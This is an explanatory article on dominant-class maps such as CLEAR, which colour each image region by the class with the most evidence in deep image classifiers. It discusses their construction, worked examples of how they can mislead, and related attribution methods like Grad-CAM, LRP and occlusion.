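# Maps that link image regions to their dominant classes in deep network classifiers

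## Class scores, heatmaps and the question heatmaps leave open

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or ten breeds of dog. A dominant-class map helps people understand one such output. It colours each location in the picture according to the class with the most evidence there, usually more brightly where that evidence is stronger. The best-known example is CLEAR (CLass-Enhanced Attentive Response), which Kumar, Wong and Taylor (2017) introduced in *Explaining the Unexplained*. They wanted to address a weakness of ordinary heatmaps, which show where the evidence for a single class lies but not the evidence for competing classes.

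### From pixels to probabilities

One of the networks Kumar and colleagues trained is small enough to trace from input to output. It is a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, and it classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99.26% accuracy. In this example, the input is a handwritten 3, a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels.

The first layer holds 32 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, learned in training. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and records the sum. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 5-by-5 filter on a 32-by-32 colour image. The filter spans three colour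 channels, so each position requires 75 products, and the image has room for 28 by 28 positions. The sums form a grid called a feature map, whose values are high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a particular angle or to opposing colours, while filters in later layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

After a convolution, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number in the feature map with zero. Without this or another nonlinear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, however many layers it had.

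The digit passes through four layers of 3-by-3 filters and then a max-pooling layer, which divides each feature map into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. A block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. Pooling halves the map's width and height and reduces the effect of small shifts of the digit, but it discards some information about exactly where in the block the 6 was.

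Another 64 filters follow. The next layer, which matters most for this subject, has ten 1 by 1 filters, one for each digit, and produces ten small maps. Each map is 14 by 14 if the convolutions pad the borders to preserve size. Each cell of the map for "3" holds a number that counts towards the answer "3".

How much of the image does one cell depend on? The name for that region is the cell's receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the width $k_l$ of the filter or pooling block in each layer $l$ and the step $s_l$ by which it moves:

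$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In the MNIST network, a single cell draws on a window of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. The window's width starts at 1 pixel. The four early convolutions add 2 pixels each, the pooling layer adds 1, and the later 3-by-3 convolution adds 4, because after pooling each of its steps spans two pixels. Other networks are far less local. The same formula gives 30 by 30 for the network that Kumar and colleagues trained on Street View house numbers, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels for VGG-16, a popular network of the mid-2010s, and 1,507 for the 152-layer version of ResNet. They observe that in the later networks of their survey the receptive field usually covers the whole image, but pixels near the centre of the field carry more weight than those at its edge. A high number in a cell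 therefore reflects evidence from around that spot and some from farther away, so it doesn't describe an isolated patch of the image.

Global average pooling comes next. The network averages all the cells of each final map, which turns ten maps into ten numbers. These are the logits, the raw scores of the ten classes. A softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities that sum to one:

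$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A class can become more probable because the evidence for it grew or because the evidence for another class shrank, and the probability alone doesn't show which happened.

According to Li and colleagues, transformers have taken over from convolutional networks in computer vision since about 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then combines information across patches over many layers and, like a convolutional network, produces logits. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, so locations in the later layers are tied even more loosely to their own pixels than in a convolutional network.

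### What a heatmap shows

A heatmap shows where an image contains evidence for one chosen class. Each location has an evidence score for that class, and the scores for all locations make up the class map. The heatmap displays this map over the image in colours from cold to hot.

There are many ways to compute the scores. The simplest method in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Others, such as DeconvNet and class activation mapping (CAM), work from the network's feature maps. These methods can produce different heatmaps for the same image, but each produces one heatmap for one chosen class.

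Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and point out that most heatmap methods address only the first question. A viewer may well have the second in mind. A map that highlights fur texture might explain well what separates huskies from shih-tzus but be irrelevant to why the network chose a dog over a cat. The viewer can't tell from the heatmap alone which reading is right.

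### Decision ambiguity

A heatmap shows which regions of an image mattered to a network's output, but not why they mattered. Kumar and colleagues call this problem decision ambiguity and illustrate it with three handwritten digits. The network labels the first digit as a 3, and the heatmap highlights strokes that make sense for a 3. It labels the second as a 2, but the highlighted curve could just as well belong to a 3, 5 or 6. It labels the third as a 3, and the heatmap seems to highlight the correct part of the digit but gives no clue why the network chose 3.

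Their examples of zeros show this more clearly. The network classified one handwritten zero correctly and misclassified another, yet both heatmaps show support from the same bottom curve. The difference appears only when each class has its own colour. Class 0 is dominant in the correctly classified zero, while class 5 is dominant in the other. The network also misclassified a zero from the house numbers, although the heatmap lies overwhelmingly on the correct curves. Nearly all the strong responses in that image belong to classes other than 0.

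The set-up partly explains these cases, because the hot regions in the comparison heatmaps show the response for the *true* class. If that class is 0, a zero will show heat on its curves whatever the network's final output. The heatmaps also mark opposing evidence in green, but the green merges all nine other digits, so it can't show which one was responsible for the error. A heatmap for class 5 would have shown the support for 5. Heatmaps can therefore provide this information, but the viewer would have to draw all ten and compare them by eye.

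Comparing heatmaps for different classes doesn't always help. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two maps of one dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin explains that such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place for every class. She complains that authors often publish only the map for the correct class, which leaves readers unable to notice the similarity. One pair of maps is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, because it can happen, a plausible heatmap for the right class is only weak evidence that the network used those pixels *for* that class.

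Evidence from medicine suggests that the problem persists beyond the small networks of 2017. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports on them. According to its developers, the model's heatmap fell on the clinically relevant region in 90.2% of chest cases, including some in which the answer was wrong. The report compares these wrong answers to cognitive errors by radiologists, who look in the right place but draw the wrong conclusion.

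Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a broader version of the question in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to detect findings such as an enlarged heart, and measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. They checked whether this concentration separated correct positive findings from false ones, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's heatmaps scored 0.484 and the transformer's 0.524. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the logit and the decision threshold, scored 0.646 and 0.660 respectively. The highest heatmap score was 0.618, for the convolutional network on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, where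 confidence scored 0.685.

Accepting any location on the chest as correct is a lenient criterion, and a stricter one might have done better. But Chapagai and colleagues also give a structural reason for doubt, which applies to networks that end in global average pooling. In these networks, the class activation map is exactly the class score, or logit, spread back over the locations the network averaged to compute it. The map can therefore show where the score came from, but it can't provide independent evidence of whether the score is right.

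### Where, how strong, and for which class

It helps to separate three questions that a single patch of red tends to blur together:

- **Where is the evidence?** This is a matter of location, and it is what heatmaps are for.
- **How strong is it?** This is the size of the evidence score. A heatmap gives it only in relative terms, since plotting software commonly stretches the colours to fill the available range and faint evidence can end up looking as hot as strong evidence.
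- **Which class does it favour?** This takes a comparison of several classes at the same location, which a heatmap of one class can't supply.

A dominant-class map adds to a heatmap by showing which class each region most supports. This explains less than Kumar and colleagues suggest when they write of conveying "why" a region matters. *TextCAM* (2025) makes a different criticism of heatmaps, that they mark important positions without explaining what visual patterns the network extracted there. Dominant-class maps don't solve this problem. Colouring a curve as "5" shows that the curve supported that class, but not whether it did so through its bend, its thickness or the gap beside it.

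"The winning class" can also mean two things: the dominant class at a location, which has the highest evidence score there, or one of the leading classes, which have the highest probabilities for the image as a whole. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, examines the leading classes for one photograph. LIME greys out parts of an image at random and records how the output changes. Google's Inception network gave the photograph a probability of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. LIME produced a separate picture for each class, showing the regions that supported it. The guitar was acoustic, and the picture for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, suggesting that it was the source of the mistake.

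Dominant and leading classes can differ completely, as a made-up example shows. A network with three classes is given a photograph of a husky on a sofa. Its final grid has four locations, with the dog's face at location 1. As in the MNIST network, the logit is the average of the scores.

| Class | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
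| Husky | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Wolf | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Sofa | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The network predicts husky, but sofa is the dominant class at three of the four locations. Sofa's colour would therefore fill most of the map, even though sofa ranks last in the output. Wolf is the most serious rival to husky, but it would not appear on the map because husky scores slightly higher at the only location with any support for wolf. A reader could therefore mistake sofa for the network's prediction and overlook wolf as a rival.

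## Building the map: score every class, then keep the strongest

CLEAR first computes a class map for every class, so that each pixel has one evidence score per class. It then keeps only the highest score at each pixel, together with the class it belongs to. This discards most of the scores, which makes the finished map easy to misread.

### Projecting class scores back to the pixels

The original version of CLEAR assumes an all-convolutional network, like the MNIST network described earlier, whose last convolutional layer has one filter per class. Many networks have no such layer. To classify ten dog breeds, Kumar and colleagues modified a standard 16-layer VGG network. They removed two fully connected layers, in which each output depends on every location, and added convolutional layers ending in ten 1-by-1 filters, one per breed.

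In the MNIST network, the filter for "3" produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is coarser than the 28-by-28 image. CLEAR carries this grid back to the pixels by going through the layers in reverse. For a layer $l$ with $K$ filters, the reverse step is

$$\hat{h}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{k,l} * w_{k,l}$$

where $z_{k,l}$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $w_{k,l}$ holds the filter's weights and $*$ stands for convolution. Each cell of the feature map adds a copy of the filter's pattern to the layer below, multiplied by the cell's value, and overlapping copies add up. Kumar and colleagues call this deconvolution and write the whole step as $G_l$. A second operation, unpooling ($U_l$), undoes max-pooling as far as possible. It returns each number to the position in its 2-by-2 block where pooling found it and puts zeros in the other three.

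Chaining these steps gives the class map for class $c$ in a network with $L$ layers:

$$R(x \mid c) = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} G_l\, U_l\right) G_L^{c}\, z_L$$

The product symbol puts the reverse steps in order with layer 1 on the left, and the calculation runs from right to left, starting at the last layer. $G_L^c$ is the reverse step for the last layer, with all weights set to zero except those of class $c$'s filter. For a handwritten digit and class "3", CLEAR takes the 14-by-14 output of that filter and spreads each value over the 64 feature maps below, in proportion to the filter's 64 weights. It then goes back through the layer that produced those maps, unpools the result to 28 by 28, and continues through the four early layers to the pixels. This network pools only once, so the other $U$ terms have no effect. CLEAR repeats the procedure for all ten digits, changing only the step through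 the last layer.

### One class and one brightness per pixel

At each pixel $x$, CLEAR now finds the dominant class $C(x)$ and its score $D(x)$:

$$C(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_c R(x \mid c), \qquad D(x) = R(x \mid C(x))$$

The argmax is the class with the highest score, rather than the score itself. To put both in one picture, CLEAR uses the HSV system, which describes a colour by its hue, its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (how bright it is):

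$$H = F(C(x)), \qquad S = 1, \qquad V = D(x)$$

$F$ is a lookup table that assigns one hue to each class. A pixel where class 5 has the highest score gets the hue for 5, and it is bright if the score is high and nearly black if the score is close to zero. The scores must be scaled to fit the brightness channel's range, and the choice of scale affects how strong faint evidence looks.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used class activation mapping (CAM) to draw separate maps of one building for the network's five leading classes. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. A dominant-class map could show that division in one picture.

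The second stage can use scores from any source. Kumar and colleagues say that the procedure extends to other networks if a method can compute a response for each class at each pixel, and they suggest that layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition or prediction difference analysis could replace deconvolution. In a later doctoral thesis, *Class Based Strategies for Understanding Neural Networks* (2020), Kumar adds SHAP to the list and explains that CLEAR relied on all-convolutional networks because few methods at the time could trace scores through fully connected layers.

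*FM-G-CAM* (Rammuni Silva and Bird, 2023) later built a map of this kind with a different first stage, Grad-CAM, which computes each class map by weighting a layer's feature maps by the gradients of the class score. FM-G-CAM then keeps the highest score at each location, sets the other classes to zero there and gives each class its own colour. The paper applies this to ResNet and DenseNet networks, neither of which has one last-layer filter per class. So $R$ is replaceable as far as the arithmetic goes, but the method that produces the scores determines what they mean and whether they can be compared between classes.

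### Four locations, three classes

A made-up example shows what the second stage keeps and discards. The image has four locations and the network has three classes. As before, each logit is the average of its class's scores.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Class B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
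| Class C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Dominant class | A | A | A | B | | |
| Its score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | | |
| Lead over runner-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | | |

Class A covers three quarters of the map, yet the network predicts B with a probability of 0.62. A class's area on the map is the number of locations where it scores highest, while its logit is the sum of its scores over all locations. A beats B by 1 at three locations but loses by 6 at the fourth, so B has the higher logit.

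The area a class dominates can change completely without changing the output. Lee, Kim and Shim (2022), in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, point out that global average pooling can give the same class score to a few strong responses as to many moderate ones. If B scored 2.25 at all four locations, its logit and every probability would stay the same, but B would be dominant everywhere.

Some real networks work exactly like the example. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes classifiers called BagNets, which score each small patch of an image for every class, average the scores across patches to get logits, and apply a softmax. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five for 87.6% of images.

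Area can still be a good guide to the output when it is measured separately for each class, as one of Brendel and Bethge's experiments suggests. They replaced every patch score above a threshold with one and every score below it with zero, so that a class's logit depended only on how many patches passed. One patch could count for several classes. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives A three locations and B all four, so B still wins. A threshold of 1.5 gives A three and B one, so the prediction changes to A. The dominant-class map resembles the second case because each location counts for only one class.

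Brightness helps a little, since location 4 is three times as bright as the others. But even adding up the brightness exactly gives 6 for each region, while B's actual total is 9. The missing 3 points come from locations 1 to 3, where B is the runner-up and the map shows only A. The map also doesn't show that A's lead there is narrow, because a score of 2 against 1 produces the same colour and brightness as 2 against 0.

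Evidence against a class disappears in the same way. Suppose that B's score at each of the first three locations is −3 instead of 1. B's logit falls from 2.25 to −0.75, and the network now predicts A with a probability of 0.72. The dominant-class map has the same colours and brightness as before, so the same map can accompany two different predictions. The green areas in Kumar and colleagues' comparison heatmaps don't supply this missing evidence, because they show support for rival classes rather than negative scores for the true class.

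Finally, the argmax returns a class even where there is hardly any evidence. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 make A dominant just as scores of 20, 1 and 0 do. If every score is negative, the argmax picks the class with the least negative score. If all are zero, common software returns whichever class is listed first. Locations with little evidence may be common, because Kumar and colleagues found that their class maps were sparse, with the evidence concentrated in small areas. CLEAR's brightness channel reduces much of the problem by making locations with near-zero scores almost black, but a version that shows only class colours would fill the empty background with meaningless labels.

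### Restoring some of what the argmax discards

The easiest remedy is to print the top classes' logits or probabilities beside the map. In the example, the reader would then see immediately that the network predicts B, even though B covers a small area.

To show the margin, a designer can use the saturation channel, which CLEAR fixes at 1. If $R_2(x)$ is the second-highest score and neither score is negative, one option is

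$$S = \frac{D(x) - R_2(x)}{D(x)}$$

Locations 1 to 3 then have a saturation of 0.5 and look pale, while location 4 has 0.83 and looks vivid. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) already used the colour channels this way to combine maps from five stages of one network into a single picture. Hue shows which stage is most active at a pixel, and the other channels show how unique that activation is and how important the pixel is. The margin doesn't identify the second-ranked class, so the reader needs a second map showing that class at each location.

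Negative evidence also needs its own map. *A matter of attitude* (2023) compares gradients across all classes at each pixel and draws two maps for the correct class. One marks pixels that would help that class most if brightened, and the other marks pixels that would help it most if darkened. Gradients measure sensitivity rather than evidence, but the same layout would work for evidence scores. Mixing negative values into the main map may work less well. Rammuni Silva and Bird end their calculation with a ReLU, which removes negative values, and found that alternatives that kept some of them tended to make the map noisier.

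A map can leave weak locations blank, as is routine in weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers train programs to outline objects using only labels for whole images. *Background Noise Reduction of Attention Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) gives each pixel the class with the highest value but labels the pixel as background if that value is below a threshold. *DuPL* (2024) labels pixels below a lower threshold as background, those above an upper threshold as object, and those in between as uncertain. An explanation could show the uncertain pixels in grey.

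However, blanking low scores can hide evidence that is weak at each location but adds up to a large share of the logit. With a threshold of 3, the example would show only B at location 4, which agrees with the prediction but hides all 6 points of A's support. Rammuni Silva and Bird acknowledge that making low scores more visible instead can bring out unwanted noise.

### Choosing which classes compete

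With ten classes, CLEAR can include them all. The Stanford collection has 120 breeds of dog, but Kumar and colleagues used only ten because a map with 120 colours would be extremely hard to read. Kumar's thesis puts the practical limit at about 20 classes. *Understanding Anatomy Classification Through Attentive Response Maps* (Kumar, Menkovski and colleagues, 2016), which was revised after CLEAR appeared, puts it at 10 to 15. The anatomy paper classified X-rays into 24 classes, so it did not use class colours. It used the same projection and took the maximum at each pixel over the 25 most active filters of the last convolutional layer, so the map shows only brightness.

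Alternatively, the map can show only some of the classes. Kumar and colleagues suggest the ten most strongly activated. Rammuni Silva and Bird use the leading classes and suggest adding them in order of probability until the total reaches a threshold such as 0.95, so that a confident prediction needs one or two colours and an ambiguous one needs more. In the four-location example, B and A together reach only 0.92, so C would also be included. Each class needs its own backward pass through the network, but the extra time is small with five classes or fewer.

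This choice can change the labels as well as the number of colours. In the earlier example of the husky on a sofa, a map limited to the two leading classes would drop sofa and label all four locations "husky", even though husky's score at three of them is only 1. The limit keeps the map focused on the likely answers, but it hides that another class had more support in most of the image.

The approach fits less well when several labels can be correct at once. Rammuni Silva and Bird show a chest X-ray for which the network predicted an enlarged heart region, a partly collapsed lung and a lung opacity. They stress that these findings often occur together and don't compete, and present the combined map as a way to see them together. But the map keeps only the highest score at each location, so it shows only one finding where two overlap.

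### Grouping locations into regions

CLEAR labels individual pixels, but people describe its maps in terms of regions, such as the bottom curve of a zero. Grouping pixels into regions requires further choices that can change which class appears to dominate.

A common way to extract regions from a map starts with a threshold. To draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues keep the locations where a class map exceeds 20% of its maximum, then take the largest connected group, in which the locations touch one another. In a dominant-class map, neighbouring locations would also need the same class to count as connected. A low threshold can merge separate patches into one region, while a high one can break a single object into fragments. In the four-location example, a threshold at 20% of the maximum brightness keeps all four locations, but one at 50% keeps only location 4.

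No single threshold suits every image. Lee and colleagues used hand-drawn object outlines to find the best threshold for each picture in a standard collection. The best values differed widely, even among pictures of dogs, and were often far from the single threshold researchers would normally apply to the whole set. Choosing a threshold is even harder when explaining a classifier, because there is no hand-drawn outline of what the network used. The practical approach is to draw the regions at several thresholds and see which ones persist.

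Keeping only the largest area is also risky when the evidence lies in separate places. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of two goldfinches in which the method picks out one bird when limited to 3% of the image and both when limited to 10%. A rule that kept only one connected area could lose the second bird.

Dividing the image into superpixels before looking at the scores avoids some of these problems. A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, a widely used algorithm for making them. SLIC places a chosen number of centres evenly across the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats until the groups are stable. This produces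 a few hundred patches of roughly equal size whose borders tend to follow visible edges.

Someone then has to decide how each patch gets its class. Suppose that the four locations form a square, with 1 and 2 above 3 and 4:

| Grouping | Dominant class | Share of area for A |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate locations | A, A, A, B | 75% |
| Two rows, scores averaged | A above, B below | 50% |
| Whole image, scores averaged | B | 0% |
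| Whole image, majority vote of locations | A | 100% |

Averaging the scores before choosing a class takes their size into account, while a majority vote counts only how many locations each class won. With averaging, larger regions also bring the map closer to the network's output. When one region covers the whole image, its average scores are the logits, so its dominant class is the predicted class, but the map no longer gives any information about location.

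Combining scores over a region can also make them more reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues studied a picture of a cat and a dog using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image changes from a plain baseline to its final form. The map for "cat" had positive and negative pixels on both animals, but their sum was positive in the box around the cat and negative in the box around the dog. Their method, XRAI, divides the image at six levels of detail so the result depends less on any one division. It also widens each segment by 5 pixels, because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. It then adds segments one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest score per unit of area.

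Dividing by area matters because a large region can collect a high total from many weak scores. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) recommends using this average, or a measure such as the 90th percentile of the scores, when regions vary greatly in size. The average and the percentile can disagree, since a small bright spot in a large patch barely moves the average but may dominate a high percentile. The paper also advises trying both coarse and fine divisions of the image.

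*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) instead keeps or drops whole superpixels, which avoids scattered fragments. A superpixel stays if a set share of its pixels passes a threshold. The method raises the threshold as far as it can while the network still makes the same prediction from the remaining superpixels alone, so the threshold depends on the network's behaviour rather than a person's preference.

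The neat borders of superpixels can mislead because they follow edges visible in the image, which the network may not treat as boundaries. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) raises this objection and instead groups locations by the classifier's internal activations.

How an image is divided into regions can matter more than the formula used to score them. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of settings for methods that cover parts of an image and measure the change in output. They compared a 7-by-7 grid with 49 SLIC superpixels, using 1,000 images and three networks. To judge each map, they hid pixels in order of their supposed influence and measured how the prediction changed. The choice of segments had a significant effect, but the scoring formula made little difference, with four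 formulas scoring between 24.0% and 25.8% on the largest random samples. Scores that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel also did better on average than one score per segment. CLEAR doesn't work by covering parts of the image, so these results may not carry over in detail, but they are a reason to keep the pixel-level map beside any version divided into regions.

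## Choosing how to trace class scores back to the image

CLEAR needs a map for every class before it can compare the classes, and there are many ways to make these maps. Some methods send a class score backwards through the whole network to the pixels. Others stop at the last feature maps, and others hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The choice of method determines how detailed the maps are, how long they take to compute, and whether the maps of two classes differ enough to compare meaningfully.

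### Sending the score back to the pixels

The plain gradient is the simplest of these methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which a pixel's weight shows how much it matters to the class score $S_c$. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient:

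$$w_c = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient of a class's score with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the sign and keep the largest value among the three colour channels. Dropping the sign is awkward for a dominant-class map, because a pixel can score highly for a class even if brightening it would lower that class's score.

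Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains how this differs from the gradient alone, using two investments that return 1.05 and 10 times the money put in. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment matters more per dollar. But if someone puts $1,000 into the first and $20 into the second, they contribute $1,050 and $200. Gradient times input measures this contribution. It also gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero. If a digit network receives its black background as zeros, the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 can never count as evidence for 3.

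Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity to share out. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use to introduce the idea, each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

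Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 5 and −2, the inputs receive relevances of 10 and −4, which add up to 6. Because every layer preserves the total, the pixel scores add up to the logit, a property called completeness.

Completeness alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. LRP is therefore a family of rules that behave differently. Ancona and colleagues prove that one of them, the epsilon rule, gives the same result as gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. Another, the $z^+$ rule, passes relevance only through positive contributions.

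The $z^+$ rule is a poor basis for comparing classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied it to every layer after the first in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image, they drew separate maps for the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical.

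Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain in *When Explanations Lie* why the $z^+$ rule produces nearly the same map for every class, apart from overall scale. Each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371 in total after each was scaled to run from 0 to 1.

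A dominant-class map built from such scores could look far more decisive than it should. If every class map is the same picture $s(x)$ multiplied by a class-specific number $\lambda_c$, the class with the largest $\lambda_c$ is dominant wherever $s(x)$ is positive. Because LRP preserves totals, this is the class with the highest logit. The whole map would take the colour of the predicted class and give no information beyond the label.

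Negative contributions can prevent this collapse. Sixt and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image, kept its maps distinct by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other. It was the only modified backward rule they tested that did so. LRP also avoided the collapse when they gave negative contributions enough weight, but its maps became noisy.

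### Reading the last feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids the journey back to the pixels. It applies to networks that average each of their last feature maps and feed the averages into one linear layer. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at one of $n$ cells, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects its average to class $c$. Then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)}_{M_c(x,y)}$$

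Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose two feature maps hold the values 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2, 2, and the class weights are 2 and −1. The network averages each map to 1 and computes a logit of 2 − 1 = 1. Weighting the cells first gives a class map of 6, 2, −2, −2, whose average is also 1. The class map therefore breaks down the logit exactly, apart from any constant that the last layer adds, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. A ReLU between the average and the logit would break this equality.

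CAM needs only the forward pass that classifies the image, plus a weighted sum for each class. But many networks don't have the structure it requires. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from VGG and retrain it, which raised its error rate from 31.2% to 33.4%.

The breakdown is exact for cells, but not for the pixels underneath them. Zhou and colleagues' version of VGG produces a map of 14 by 14 cells. When the map is stretched over a 224-pixel image, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. But each cell draws on a window 228 pixels wide, larger than the image, according to the receptive-field formula given earlier. The score of a bright square over a dog's ear may therefore come partly from the muzzle, the collar or the grass.

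The networks used for CLEAR already contain exact class maps. In the MNIST network, these are the ten 14-by-14 grids in the last layer, which Kumar and colleagues then project back to the pixels. Projection adds detail but loses completeness, because it multiplies each value by many filter weights without preserving the total. A designer who wants an exact breakdown could pick the dominant class directly on the coarse grid.

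Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other final layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the logit at every cell of a feature map $A^k$ and average these gradients to get the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass for each class. In a network where CAM can be used, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor, and its map is the CAM map with the negative values removed. In the standard VGG-16, a box drawn around the Grad-CAM map for the top prediction missed the labelled object or had the wrong class in 56.5% of cases. The error rate was 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient.

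Averaging the gradients can also put the evidence in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at two cells, where the gradients are +1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM shows nothing from this map, although one cell raised the score and the other lowered it. *HiResCAM* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps, which gives +2 and −2. When the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer, the result is an exact breakdown of the logit, even without average pooling.

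Draelos and Carin tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, and measured how much of each map fell in the organs where the abnormality could occur. With ordinary training, the figures were almost the same, 20.1% for Grad-CAM and 20.7% for HiResCAM. After they added a training penalty for evidence outside those organs, the figures rose to 21.4% and 27.6%. But they computed that penalty from HiResCAM maps, which favours HiResCAM. The algebra is a stronger reason to prefer HiResCAM than these figures are.

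### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion tests the effect of a region directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop means the hidden region supported that class.

Zeiler and Fergus also drew a map of the most probable class for each position of the square, an early relative of the dominant-class map. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicts "Pomeranian" at most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square covers the dog's face and leaves the ball visible. The colours therefore mean nearly the opposite of those in CLEAR, because the face takes the colour of the class that wins when the face is covered.

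Every forward pass returns scores for all classes, so occlusion takes as many passes for ten classes as for a thousand. The number of passes depends on how many positions are hidden, and hiding each pixel of a 224-by-224 image separately takes more than 50,000. Larger squares are faster, but their size affects which regions the map highlights as well as its level of detail. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

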